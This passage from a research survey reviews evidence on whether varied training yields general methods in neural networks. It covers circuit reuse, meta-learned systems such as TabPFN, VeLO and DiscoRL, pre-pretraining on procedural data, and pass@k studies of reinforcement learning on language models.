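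The separation is weaker among less important neurons. When Han and colleagues included the top 5%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. They repeated the disruption at this level in one model, and accuracy in other domains fell by about 17 points. Their method can also miss a shared procedure. It compares a neuron's activations on two versions of a problem, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and gives the neuron a score of zero if it is equally active on both. A neuron that made the model split both problems into parts would therefore not count as important. The tasks also required immediate answers, which left little room for such a procedure.

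How much of a model different tasks appear to share depends heavily on the size of the parts that researchers compare. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five smaller models. When they compared whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, the tasks seemed to share almost everything. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. For individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. In one model, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, but 14 of them were entire blocks containing thousands of neurons. Different tasks may use different neurons in the same block.

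Earlier researchers had taken shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. One study found that two tasks shared 78% of their attention heads. Li and Subramani reply that a component may be necessary for every task, including unrelated ones. They also found that typically only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one example of a task mattered in at least half of that task's examples. Two tasks could therefore use different neurons and still use the same method.

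A stricter test is to move an operation from one problem to another. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes an attention head that a model needed for calculations with times. Researchers copied the head's activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. If the head carried out the addition, this should have made the model add. The score of the addition answer rose, but it rose even more in a control where the operation stayed the same. The head apparently carried general information about the problem. In a comparable test, by contrast, replacing Anthropic's digit feature changed the predicted year in exactly the right way.

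The best evidence for reuse across fields comes from logic. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a few attention heads that models use for deduction in artificial problems. Removing them also made the models worse at two other collections of logic problems, where they kept the format of a logical argument without its substance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, removing the heads for any one of three roles in deduction did about as much harm as removing random heads, but removing the heads for all three did substantially more. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which removing heads used for translation also made models worse at judging whether sentences were acceptable and at answering multiple-choice questions.

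Li and Subramani's objection applies to both results, because a head can be necessary for many tasks without carrying out the same reasoning step in each. Trained networks contain exact algorithms, and they reuse some components across several tasks, but researchers have shown reuse across whole fields in only a few cases. None of these experiments isolated a component that breaks problems into parts, or checks and backtracks, in more than one field.

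## Training systems to discover learning algorithms

The small networks in the circuit experiments found methods for tasks such as addition, but each method worked only on the task its network was trained on. Researchers can aim for a more reusable method through *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. They train a system on a huge number of generated tasks and score it on how well it learns each one. Because the answers differ from task to task, the system does well only if it acquires a way of learning them. Meta-learning is the most direct test of whether varied training produces a general method.

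### Two loops

The *inner loop* learns one task, such as predicting from a bank's records which borrowers will repay. The *outer loop* changes the learner so that it learns the next task better. When the outer loop ends, the developers freeze the learner and give it tasks it has never seen.

In some systems, the inner loop is in-context learning, and the outer loop is ordinary gradient descent on the network's weights. In others, the inner loop trains a separate network from scratch, and the outer loop improves the rule for updating its weights.

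People still decide which tasks to generate, what counts as success, how to build the learner and what information it receives. Clune proposed automating the choice of tasks as well, but researchers have only partly done this. For example, *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) describes an earlier system, GROOVE, which adjusts a series of grid-world games according to how far a learned rule lags behind a reference algorithm, but people had already designed the family of grid worlds.

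Byrnes expected the outer loop to require too much compute. Designers reduce the compute it needs by keeping the inner tasks small or short, but this can limit what the learner can handle later.

### From invented tables to real ones

TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, fills in missing values in a column of a table. Given a hospital's records of patients with known diagnoses, it can estimate a new patient's diagnosis without further training. Its inner loop, which learns from those records, is a single pass through the network.

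The training tables are synthetic. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes how a program generates each one:

1. Choose the number of rows and columns at random.
2. Draw a random diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects.
3. Fill the variables that have no causes with random noise, and calculate the others from their causes with randomly chosen functions.
4. Pick some variables as the visible columns and another as the one to predict.

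The program then applies some final processing, and the network learns to predict the hidden entries. The best possible prediction for a new row *x*\*, given the completed rows *D*, is

*p*(*y*\* | *x*\*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y*\* | *x*\*, *φ*) *p*(*φ* | *D*) d*φ*,

where *φ* is a process that might have generated the table. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes, giving more weight to those that fit the completed rows. Suppose only two processes are possible and they were equally likely at the start. One gives a borrower a 90% chance of repaying and the other gives 20%. If the completed rows are three times as probable under the first process, the prediction is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 72.5%.

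No computer can calculate this average exactly for a realistic collection of processes, and the network isn't programmed to try. But among all the training tables that look like this one, 72.5% of such borrowers repay, so a network that minimises its prediction error learns to output 72.5%. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that TabPFN was trained on about 130 million synthetic datasets. The regression networks stopped memorising after tens of thousands of tasks, but each of their tasks was a set of eight weights, which is much simpler than a table.

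The method transfers well to real data. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) reported that the model's most accurate variant ranked first of 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets. It won 96% of its comparisons with the best method that was not a pretrained table model. TabPFN-3.5 can handle a million rows and 6,000 columns, up from 1,000 rows and 100 columns for the first TabPFN.

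TabPFN-3.5 does less well when the new rows differ systematically from the completed ones. Some tests in BeyondArena, a harder benchmark, require predictions about a hospital or country missing from the completed rows, or about a later period. Ordinary neural networks tuned for each table still did best on those tests and on very large tables. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of these networks.

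Prior Labs had narrowed the gap partly by changing the synthetic tables. For TabPFN-3.5, it generated more tables in which the rows to predict came from a different group. For TabPFN-3, it had similarly added tables with spatial patterns, changes over time and rapid oscillations, which an earlier version had handled badly. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which describes a rival set of models, states the general rule that such a model works on a real table to the extent that the table resembles the synthetic ones. Much of TabPFN's breadth therefore comes from people noticing weaknesses and adding training tasks to cover them.

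The effect of the training tasks alone is hard to measure because developers usually change the network as well. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) makes this criticism of the second version of TabPFN, and the latest version also has a wider network and a new way of representing numbers. Synthetic tables are not essential. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites one model that became competitive by training on real tables and another that improved when its developers added real tables after the synthetic ones.

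### Sequences from random programs

Designers can avoid choosing particular kinds of pattern by generating tasks with random programs. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict how the outputs of such programs continue. The programs ran on a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can run any algorithm. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so the best possible predictor is a limited version of Solomonoff induction. They concluded that such data is useful for meta-learning and can lead networks towards universal prediction strategies.

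The programs have to be limited in length and running time, and the network only approximates the ideal predictor. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much the approximation matters. Let *w* be the share of training sequences that come from a particular task, and let *η* be the number of bits by which the network's average loss on a whole sequence exceeds the minimum. The network's total squared error on that task, over a sequence of any length, is at most about

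1.1 × (log₂(1/*w*) + *η*/*w*).

For the ideal predictor, *η* is zero and only the logarithm remains. If a task's program is *K* bits long, *w* is roughly 2^−*K*, so the limit on the ideal predictor's error grows only in proportion to *K*. If a network falls short of the ideal by 0.01 bits, the limit rises from about 11 to 22 for a task with a 10-bit program, and from about 33 to nearly 12 million for a task with a 30-bit program.

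These are upper limits, but Li and Teng proved that errors of this order can occur on infinitely many tasks. For example, a network could predict well except on sequences with a particular rare opening, after which it guesses at random. The opening almost never appears in training, so these errors hardly affect the average loss. But the network fails every time on a task whose sequences all begin that way. When tasks are weighted by their share of the training data, the average extra squared error is only of the order of *η*.

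A model can therefore have an excellent average score and still do very poorly on rare, complicated problems. Generating more examples of those problems can help, because a larger *w* lowers the limit. This supports Prior Labs' approach of adding the kinds of tables its model performed poorly on.

No program can approximate the full version of Solomonoff induction closely enough for the guarantee to apply, because any computable predictor's total error grows without limit on a sequence like the one in Legg's proof. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical chapter on the theory, therefore argues that there is no universal learning method. The choice of machine also affects which programs are short. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal learner that would spread probability over many possible machines, but no computer can run that learner either.

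### A learned optimiser

An *optimiser* is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. The simplest one subtracts a fixed multiple of each weight's gradient from that weight, while common ones such as Adam also use running averages of past gradients. *VeLO* (2022) replaces such formulas with neural networks. For each block of weights in the network being trained, a recurrent network sets the parameters of a much smaller network, which calculates the change to every weight in the block.

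*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) describes the outer loop, which altered VeLO's weights in pairs of opposite random directions, measured how well each altered version trained other networks, and moved the weights towards the versions that did better. The tasks covered eight types of network, including image classifiers and language models, and the problems grew larger as training went on. Training took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 333 years on one of Google's AI chips.

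The aim was an optimiser that worked on new problems without tuning. *VeLO* (2022) reports that its optimiser fell behind hand-designed ones on networks with more than about 500 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it did worse than the standard optimiser Adafactor, which was untuned and used a quarter as much data per step. Few of the training tasks involved networks with as many as 25 million parameters. Small tasks had kept the outer loop's compute manageable, but a better optimiser is most valuable for large networks. The 2023 re-test also found that VeLO was no faster than competing optimisers at reducing training error on a standard set of problems.

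Some later learned optimisers were built for a narrower purpose, training agents that learn from rewards. *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one, and *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) describes another, called OPEN. An agent's data change as its behaviour changes, and its network can gradually lose the ability to learn. OPEN's inputs therefore include how far training has progressed and how well the network can still adapt, as well as gradient statistics. OPEN works within PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, so people supply more of the method than they did for VeLO.

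### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, learns more of the algorithm. An ordinary reinforcement-learning rule specifies both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. Usually the agent predicts its future reward and improves the prediction by *bootstrapping*, or learning from its own later estimates. For example, someone who expects a journey to take 30 minutes, but after 5 minutes estimates that 28 remain, can correct the first estimate to 33 without waiting to arrive.

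In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced the learning rule with a *meta-network*. A population of agents plays different games, and each agent makes some predictions whose meaning nobody has defined. The meta-network reads an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and sets targets for the agent's behaviour and next predictions. The agent then adjusts its weights towards those targets. The outer loop calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the updated agents' rewards, and adjusts the meta-network to increase them. The meta-network starts out random, so the initial learning rule is random too.

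The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games and then trained new agents on two unfamiliar collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. The researchers added those collections to the training games to produce Disco103. They tested both versions on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. It also worked on games with very different images and actions, and on larger agents than those used for discovery. Its performance rose with the number, diversity and complexity of the training games, as the argument from variety implies. But going from 57 games to 103 changed all three at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

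Gaspard reports that Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, and that Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps of play. He tried a source of tasks that needed much less computation, a set of 16 games in which random neural networks determined what happened and what earned a reward. The outer loop took about 616 GPU-hours. The resulting rule did better than its untrained version on all 26 test games, which included four new generated games and six designed by people.

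On the new generated games, the rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, a standard algorithm. Its gains were smaller on the games designed by people, and it scored below DQN on all of them. In a lunar-landing game, the untrained rule scored −185, the trained rule 47 and DQN 188. Training on random games therefore improved the rule's performance on human-designed games, but far too little to make it competitive. Gaspard can't tell whether the shortfall came from too little variety or too little training, and he ran the discovery process only once.

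Disco103 has also had mixed results when an agent has to learn alongside a partner. In a cooking game, Luo and Li found that agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for agents trained with a multi-agent version of PPO. In a short navigation task, however, the team's score rose by 1.07, but the Disco103 agent did slightly worse than before when paired with the original version of its partner. The team had improved because the partner learned and the two agents adjusted to each other.

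### Variety, transfer and cost

| System | Variety of training tasks | How far the result transferred | Cost of the outer loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | Tables from random cause-and-effect diagrams; about 130 million for an earlier version | To real tables in many fields; weaker on very large tables, unseen groups and later periods | More than 8 trillion tokens for TabPFN-3 |
| Universal predictors | Outputs of random programs of limited length and running time | In theory, good on average but possibly very poor on rare, complex sequences | Rises as designers relax the limits on programs |
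| VeLO | Training runs for eight types of network, mostly small | To new problems, but it fell behind above about 500 million parameters | 4,000 TPU-months |
| DiscoRL | 57 games, later 103 | To unfamiliar games and larger agents; mixed with learning partners | 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours (Disco103) |

The compute figures are in different units, so they can't be ranked exactly, but VeLO clearly used far more than DiscoRL. VeLO's training tasks varied in kind but not in size, and it failed when the size changed. TabPFN had trouble with unseen groups until its developers generated more training tables that included them. In these cases, the number of training tasks matters less than whether they vary in the same ways as the tasks the system will face later.

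Each of the four learners also handles only one format. TabPFN can learn from a medical or financial table but can't learn to play a game, and DiscoRL can't fill in a table. Their methods are more general than a program for a single table or game, but less general than splitting a problem into parts.

### New ideas or new combinations

VeLO is the easiest to explain as a recombination of known methods, because its inputs include running averages of gradients and of their squares, and a statistic borrowed from Adafactor, all of which hand-designed optimisers already use. For TabPFN and the universal predictors, mathematicians already knew the ideal solution, but nobody can compute it in full. Any new idea must therefore be in how the network approximates it. To find out whether there is one, researchers would have to extract the approximation method from the weights, as they did for modular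 addition.

DiscoRL has a better claim to novelty, because training alone determined what some of its predictions mean. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues found that these predictions capture upcoming events, such as large rewards, and how varied the agent's future choices will be. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) reports that an earlier rule, trained in a similar way, developed its own alternative to the usual estimate of future reward, along with a form of bootstrapping. The rule had trained only on toy problems, but it could also train agents to play Atari games.

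In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) examined a memory that Disco103 carries from one update to the next. Disco103 learned a simple catching game well whether Luo multiplied the rewards by 0.001 or by 1,000. When Luo erased the memory after every update, Disco103 no longer learned well from the smaller rewards. A standard algorithm with a hand-designed method for adjusting to reward size handled the largest rewards but scored near zero with the smallest. Disco103 had therefore learned a mechanism that worked across a wider range of reward sizes than the hand-designed method.

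Other results support the view that DiscoRL recombines known ideas. Its agents still estimate future reward in the ordinary way and reuse stored experience, because people built both into the system. Luo found that Disco103 seemed to recover much faster than DQN when the controls of the catching game were reversed, but DQN did slightly better once both could store the same amount of past experience. In a test of exploration where the reward lies at the end of a long chain of correct choices, Disco103 reached the same depth as DQN and another standard algorithm, A2C.

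The evidence fits a learning rule with some new parts inside a familiar framework. But the methods don't have to be new to people to support the claim that varied training leads to general methods. If a network starts out random and learns to use bootstrapping, it has discovered that method, even though researchers already knew about it.

Improving on a good existing algorithm is harder. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) describes an automated search for changes to GRPO, an algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning. The researchers used the best candidate to train a 3-billion-parameter model and tested it on 632 new coding problems. This model solved 146 on average, and a model trained with unmodified GRPO solved 147.

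## Pretraining on abstract patterns without meaning

TabPFN learned from invented tables and then worked on real ones, but its task was always to fill in a table. Researchers have set up a harder test of transfer by training a network on the output of simple programs, such as strings of brackets or changing patterns on a grid, and then training the same network on ordinary text. The programs' output, called *procedural data*, has no meaning in human language and contains no facts. A model that gets better at chemistry after training on algebra textbooks may have picked up some chemistry from them, but procedural data rules out that explanation. If training on it helps a model learn language, mathematics or code, the model must have gained something other than knowledge.

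The gain from pretraining might not come from a learned method. Pretraining changes the size of a network's weights, and networks learn faster from some starting sizes than from others. Researchers test for this by comparing the pretrained network with one whose weights have the same sizes but no learned structure.

The extra phase is called *pre-pretraining*, and it is usually at most a few per cent of all training. Brackets and words need different vocabularies, so before training on text, developers often replace the parts of the network that convert tokens to and from numbers. They keep the rest of the network, and all the weights can still change during text training.

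### Structure from random numbers

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) explains how meaningless data can be worth learning from. A network can learn nothing from a string of random characters, but if the string first passes through another network with random weights, the output is partly predictable because certain characters and sequences recur. Bloem compares a monkey at a typewriter, which must type every character of Shakespeare by luck, with a monkey at a computer, which only has to chance on a shorter program that prints the same text.

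Bloem gets around the no-free-lunch theorems by relying on patterns that hold across much of the data a computer could generate from random bits. For example, a character common at the start of a string is probably common at the end too. Over many samples, the network should learn patterns like this and average out those specific to a single string.

Bloem trained transformers only on such data and then had them predict six simple datasets they had never seen. The models did better than chance on all six, and larger models did better than smaller ones. On some of the datasets, though, they did worse than a simple method that counts which characters tend to follow the previous few.

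### Neural cellular automata

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used a source of data whose complexity they could control. A *neural cellular automaton* resembles the Game of Life, but a small neural network takes the place of the fixed rule. They generated each training sequence as follows:

1. Fill a grid of 12 by 12 cells with random digits from 0 to 9, and treat opposite edges as joined.
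2. Give a small network random weights. It reads a cell and its eight neighbours and outputs the cell's next digit. Apply it to every cell at once, and repeat to produce a series of grids.
3. Keep the series only if the compression program gzip cannot shrink it to less than half its size. This removes grids that freeze or soon repeat themselves.
4. Cut each grid into 36 blocks of 2 by 2 cells, give each of the 10,000 possible blocks its own token, and write out the grids in order, up to 2,048 tokens.

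Each sequence holds about 53 grids and has a new rule. The transformer is never given the rule, so to predict the next block it has to infer the rule from the early grids and apply it to the later ones, without being shown how to do either.

Lee and colleagues trained models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of this data, and then on web text, mathematics or code. They measured *perplexity*, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. Pre-pretraining on the grids typically lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%, and models reached an ordinary model's final perplexity up to 1.6 times faster. A 6% reduction is only about 0.09 bits per token, but improvements in reasoning also appear as small changes on this scale.

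Models trained first on grids finished with perplexity about 5% lower than models trained first on ordinary text, even though the text phase used 1.6 billion tokens, nearly ten times as much data. Lee and colleagues suggest that a new model mostly learns shallow, local patterns from text, whereas every grid sequence requires it to infer a rule.

The effect on problem solving was less consistent. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the share solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. The models showed no significant gain on HumanEval, a programming test.

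The grid-trained networks also contained 22 times as many *induction heads* as networks with random weights. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it, which helps continue almost any pattern. But models trained only on text develop induction heads too, so training on grids may only have produced them sooner.

### Small amounts of simpler data

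Even simpler programs can help. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, used short sequences from tasks such as sorting a list, removing duplicates from it, or merging two lists. About 2 million tokens of this data, or 0.1% to 0.3% of the amount of ordinary data, was enough to improve later learning. They also measured how much ordinary data it could replace:

| Ordinary data | Tokens in the full run | Procedural tokens added | Ordinary data needed for the same error |
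|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 655 million | 2.1 million | 55% |
| Code with comments | 1 billion | 2.1 million | 67% |
| Mathematics exercises | 1.6 billion | 10.4 million | 86% |

More procedural data was not always better. Jiang and colleagues tested tiny transformers on single skills to find out what the models were learning. In one test, the model saw 30 labelled values and had to recall one of them. Training on nested brackets raised accuracy on this test from about 10% to 98%. Other kinds of data worked best for other skills, such as addition.

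The improvement depended on the order of the symbols, since it disappeared when the researchers shuffled them within each procedural sequence. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement. This means that, for these skills, the networks had learned more than a useful scale for their weights. The evidence is weaker for language. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* that shuffled weights kept part of the benefit in language modelling and sorting.

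### Stacks and queues

*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the details matter. Its data simulate a *stack*, a memory in which the last item added is the first one removed. The model reads a long series of instructions, such as "add A, add B, remove, add C", and has to list what remains in the stack, which in this example is A and C.

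The researchers trained models of 135 million and 360 million parameters on this task, then on educational web text, and finally on questions that require several facts. To answer "Where was the director of this film born?", for example, a model must identify the director before it can find the birthplace. They scored answers by F1, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely the words match the correct answer. Stack training raised the smaller model's score by 3.9 points on MuSiQue, a set of such questions. The models were no better at predicting text, and the larger one was slightly worse.

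The gains were limited to chained questions, where each step needs the answer to the one before. Stack training gave no consistent benefit on questions that compare or combine separate facts, such as which of two directors was born first. In an artificial test, models had to follow up to four links through a scrambled list of connections. Small models with stack training learned to follow chains of every length almost perfectly, while those trained only on text still failed on some four-link chains.

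Shinnick and colleagues then replaced the stack with a *queue*, where the oldest item leaves first. The same instructions now leave B and C. Models trained on queues predicted text equally well, but they answered the questions worse than models with no procedural training. A possible reason is that queues allow a shortcut, in which the model counts the removals, skips that many of the earliest items, and copies the rest. With a stack, it has to match each removal to a particular item, which is more like following a chain of facts.

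The timing of the stack phase also mattered. The researchers inserted it at five different points in text training. It helped most at the very beginning, helped less in the middle, and gave no benefit on average at the end. When it came first, its advantage lasted at every later checkpoint they tested, over billions of tokens of text. The early phase therefore seems to change what the model learns from the text that follows, rather than only supplying a skill that the model could add at any time.

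### Formal derivations

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) tried data closer to reasoning. They collected 247 patterns of logical inference, such as deriving Q from "if P then Q" and P. A program worked backwards from a conclusion, choosing patterns that could lead to it, until it reached a set of premises. The model then had to predict the next step from the premises, the goal and the steps so far. Unlike the grids, these derivations demonstrate a method, so the experiment tests whether a method transfers but not whether a model can discover one.

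A model with 254 million parameters was trained first on about 2.5 billion tokens of logical derivations, then on roughly 100 billion tokens of text. It averaged 87.4% on 17 tests of skills such as word formation and reading comprehension, compared with 77.3% for a model trained only on text, 80.3% for one trained first on brackets, and 76.8% for one trained first on sorting and similar tasks. The logic-trained model also reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the text-only model, although its final perplexity was only about 1% lower.

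The ten-point difference probably overstates the benefit. Cheng and colleagues kept only the tests on which at least one model with pre-pretraining reached 80%, so they would have excluded any test on which only the ordinary model reached that score.

### Whether better ordinary training removes the gain

Some of the reported benefit came from weak baselines. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the cellular-automaton experiments and found that training on the grids first improved perplexity by 5.4%. They then reduced the size of the random numbers that initially represent each token. This change alone improved the text-only model by 9.0%, and the grids no longer gave any advantage.

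They also tuned the starting weights for each method and added procedural data to a fixed amount of text. Training on brackets and grids still helped when the model had only 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage disappeared by 1 billion. When procedural data and text shared a fixed computing budget, the procedural data never improved text prediction, and even training again on the same 100 million tokens of text helped more.

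Stern and colleagues also point out a problem with the comparison between grids and ordinary text. Earlier studies restarted the optimiser and its learning schedule between the two phases, even when both phases used text. In their own experiments, restarting the optimiser made the text-only model worse, which may partly explain the surprising result that 164 million grid tokens outperformed 1.6 billion text tokens.

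Chance can also produce apparent gains. An earlier study reported that a model with a billion parameters needed 33% less text after training on brackets, but it relied on a single run. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) repeated the approach in six languages, with three runs of each setup. Among the smallest models, 20 of 48 setups improved in every run, 6 got worse in every run, and 22 gave mixed results. English did best, with consistent gains in seven of eight setups.

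The strongest evidence for a lasting effect comes from *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on four mixtures of text and code. In 9 of 12 combinations of model size and mixture, training on brackets first raised the average score on ten benchmarks by at least 0.6 points. Training on ordinary text for the same number of extra steps made little difference. In a longer run, a 3-billion-parameter model with bracket training scored higher after 63 billion tokens than one without it did after 84 billion.

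These results conflict less than they seem to. Stern and colleagues mainly measured how well models predict text, and the stack experiments found benefits that this measure does not capture. But Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the starting weights and ran each setup only once in most comparisons, so some of their gains might shrink under the same checks.

The studies also differ on whether models retain anything from this pretraining after they switch to text. Stern and colleagues found that models quickly lost their ability to predict grids and brackets once text training began. Mixing in the procedural data throughout preserved that ability but did not significantly improve text prediction. The stack-trained models, however, kept their advantage on chained questions. A model may lose its skill at the original exercise and still keep something useful from learning it, but nobody has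 identified what that is inside the network.

### Choosing data by epiplexity

Another approach is to look for a property that makes data useful for many tasks. A natural candidate is epiplexity, the amount of structure in data that a learner with limited computing power can extract. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on each of five collections of text and code. Models trained on collections with higher epiplexity tended to do better on unrelated tests, with a correlation of 0.88, though five collections is a very small sample.

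They then built a system that estimates during training which sources would add the most epiplexity and draws more text from them. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 43.3% on ten tests, compared with 42.2% without selection and 42.8% with the best existing method.

In a second system, one copy of GPT-2 wrote text to train another copy, and was rewarded when its text increased the learner's epiplexity. The learner's average score on a set of language tests rose from 73.9 to 76.7. But text from an unchanged copy of GPT-2 raised it to 76.0, so the reward accounted for only 0.7 points of the gain. About four-fifths of the improvement came from one test of grammatical judgement, where the original model's scores varied widely between runs. When both networks started from random weights, the procedure gave no benefit. Epiplexity may help developers choose among good sources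 of training data, but in this experiment, rewarding it did not make up for a lack of earlier training on human text.

### General habits or particular skills

Procedural training might give a model general computational habits, such as looking for a hidden rule and applying it consistently. The variety of successful transfers supports this reading. Training on grids helped models with web text, mathematics and code. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites experiments in which training on formal languages helped models process images, and training on music helped them learn language.

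Alternatively, each kind of data might train a particular skill that matches the later task. This fits the failure of queues and the different effects of different programs. It also fits the grid experiments, where fairly simple grids helped most with code, which compresses well, and complex grids helped most with web text, which compresses less. The benefit of a general habit should not depend so much on how well the grids' complexity matches that of the later data.

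Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that one skill, finding a specific item earlier in a sequence, could explain much of the breadth of the gains. Brackets require a model to find the matching symbol far back in the sequence, and grids require it to find the same cell in an earlier grid. In 3-billion-parameter models, training on brackets raised the average score by 1.3 points, and training on grids raised it by 1.2. Both also made the models better at repeating a list of words from earlier in a text, but neither reliably improved their grammar. Removing duplicates only requires a record of which symbols have appeared, and training on that task lowered the average score by 7.2 points, although it had helped the smaller models of Jiang and colleagues.

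Retrieval is useful wherever an answer depends on something earlier in the text, so this narrow skill can produce gains across many fields. The evidence favours this explanation over a general habit of reasoning. The evidence still partly supports the claim that models can discover general-purpose problem-solving methods, because a network can learn retrieval from meaningless data without being shown how, then use it on language. But finding an earlier item is much simpler than deciding how to split a problem into parts.

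People also chose the programs, often from several candidates, and could not reliably predict which would work. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) describes an attempt to automate this choice by searching over data-generating programs and scoring each by how well a network trained on its output later performs.

All these models are small. The stack experiments used models of up to 360 million parameters, the main experiments on text by Stern and colleagues up to 881 million, and the grid experiments up to 3 billion. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, gained an average of only 0.6 points from pretraining on brackets, compared with 1.3 for a 3-billion-parameter model on the same mixture of text. Larger models may learn retrieval from text so easily that they don't need to train on brackets first. But the 7-billion-parameter model had also trained on much less text for its size, and its largest gain,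 1.0 point, came at the end of its run.

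## When reinforcement learning selects methods the model already has

The networks in the procedural-data experiments were small and started with little prior knowledge. A large language model has trained on trillions of tokens of human text before developers apply reinforcement learning, so it may already have useful methods that it seldom uses. Rewarding the few attempts that use them could raise the model's score a lot without teaching it anything new. Many researchers think this is most of what reinforcement learning does to language models.

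GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the experiments, makes this plausible. It compares a group of the model's own answers to one problem, each with a reward *r* of 1 or 0, and gives each answer the weight

*A* = (*r* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If one answer in four is right, GRPO gives it a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong answer a weight of about −0.58. GRPO can therefore reinforce only what the model has just written, although after many rounds, training has changed the model that writes the answers.

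### Giving the base model more attempts

If reinforcement learning only selects methods, a base model should solve the same problems as the trained one when it has enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, which they estimated from *n* answers to each problem, *c* of them correct:

pass@k = 1 − (*n* − *c* choose *k*) / (*n* choose *k*), averaged over all problems.

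They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved at least once in 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the model's score when it had one attempt at each problem but lowered its score when it had 256. The same pattern appeared in other models and in tests of programming and visual reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. Yue and colleagues also found that, on two of the problems, the base model assigned the trained model's answers as high a probability as the answers it was itself most likely to write.

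The losses probably occur on problems the model rarely solves. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and training samples eight answers, all eight are wrong in 92% of groups. Those groups do nothing to protect the rare solution, and updates from easier problems can make it rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that developers should treat preserving rare solutions, making common ones more likely and discovering new ones as separate goals, because a single reward for correct answers mixes them.

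Imitation had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. It had apparently learned methods from DeepSeek-R1 that it could not easily have produced itself.

### Lucky guesses and unfinished answers

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Pass@k* that pass@k therefore partly measures luck when *k* is large. They propose counting a problem as solved only if a minimum share of the answers is correct. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the successful solutions to the hardest problems. For 24 of the 25 hardest school problems that the base model solved, at least one solution was sound. They also found the crossover in programming,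 where guessing rarely passes a set of tests.

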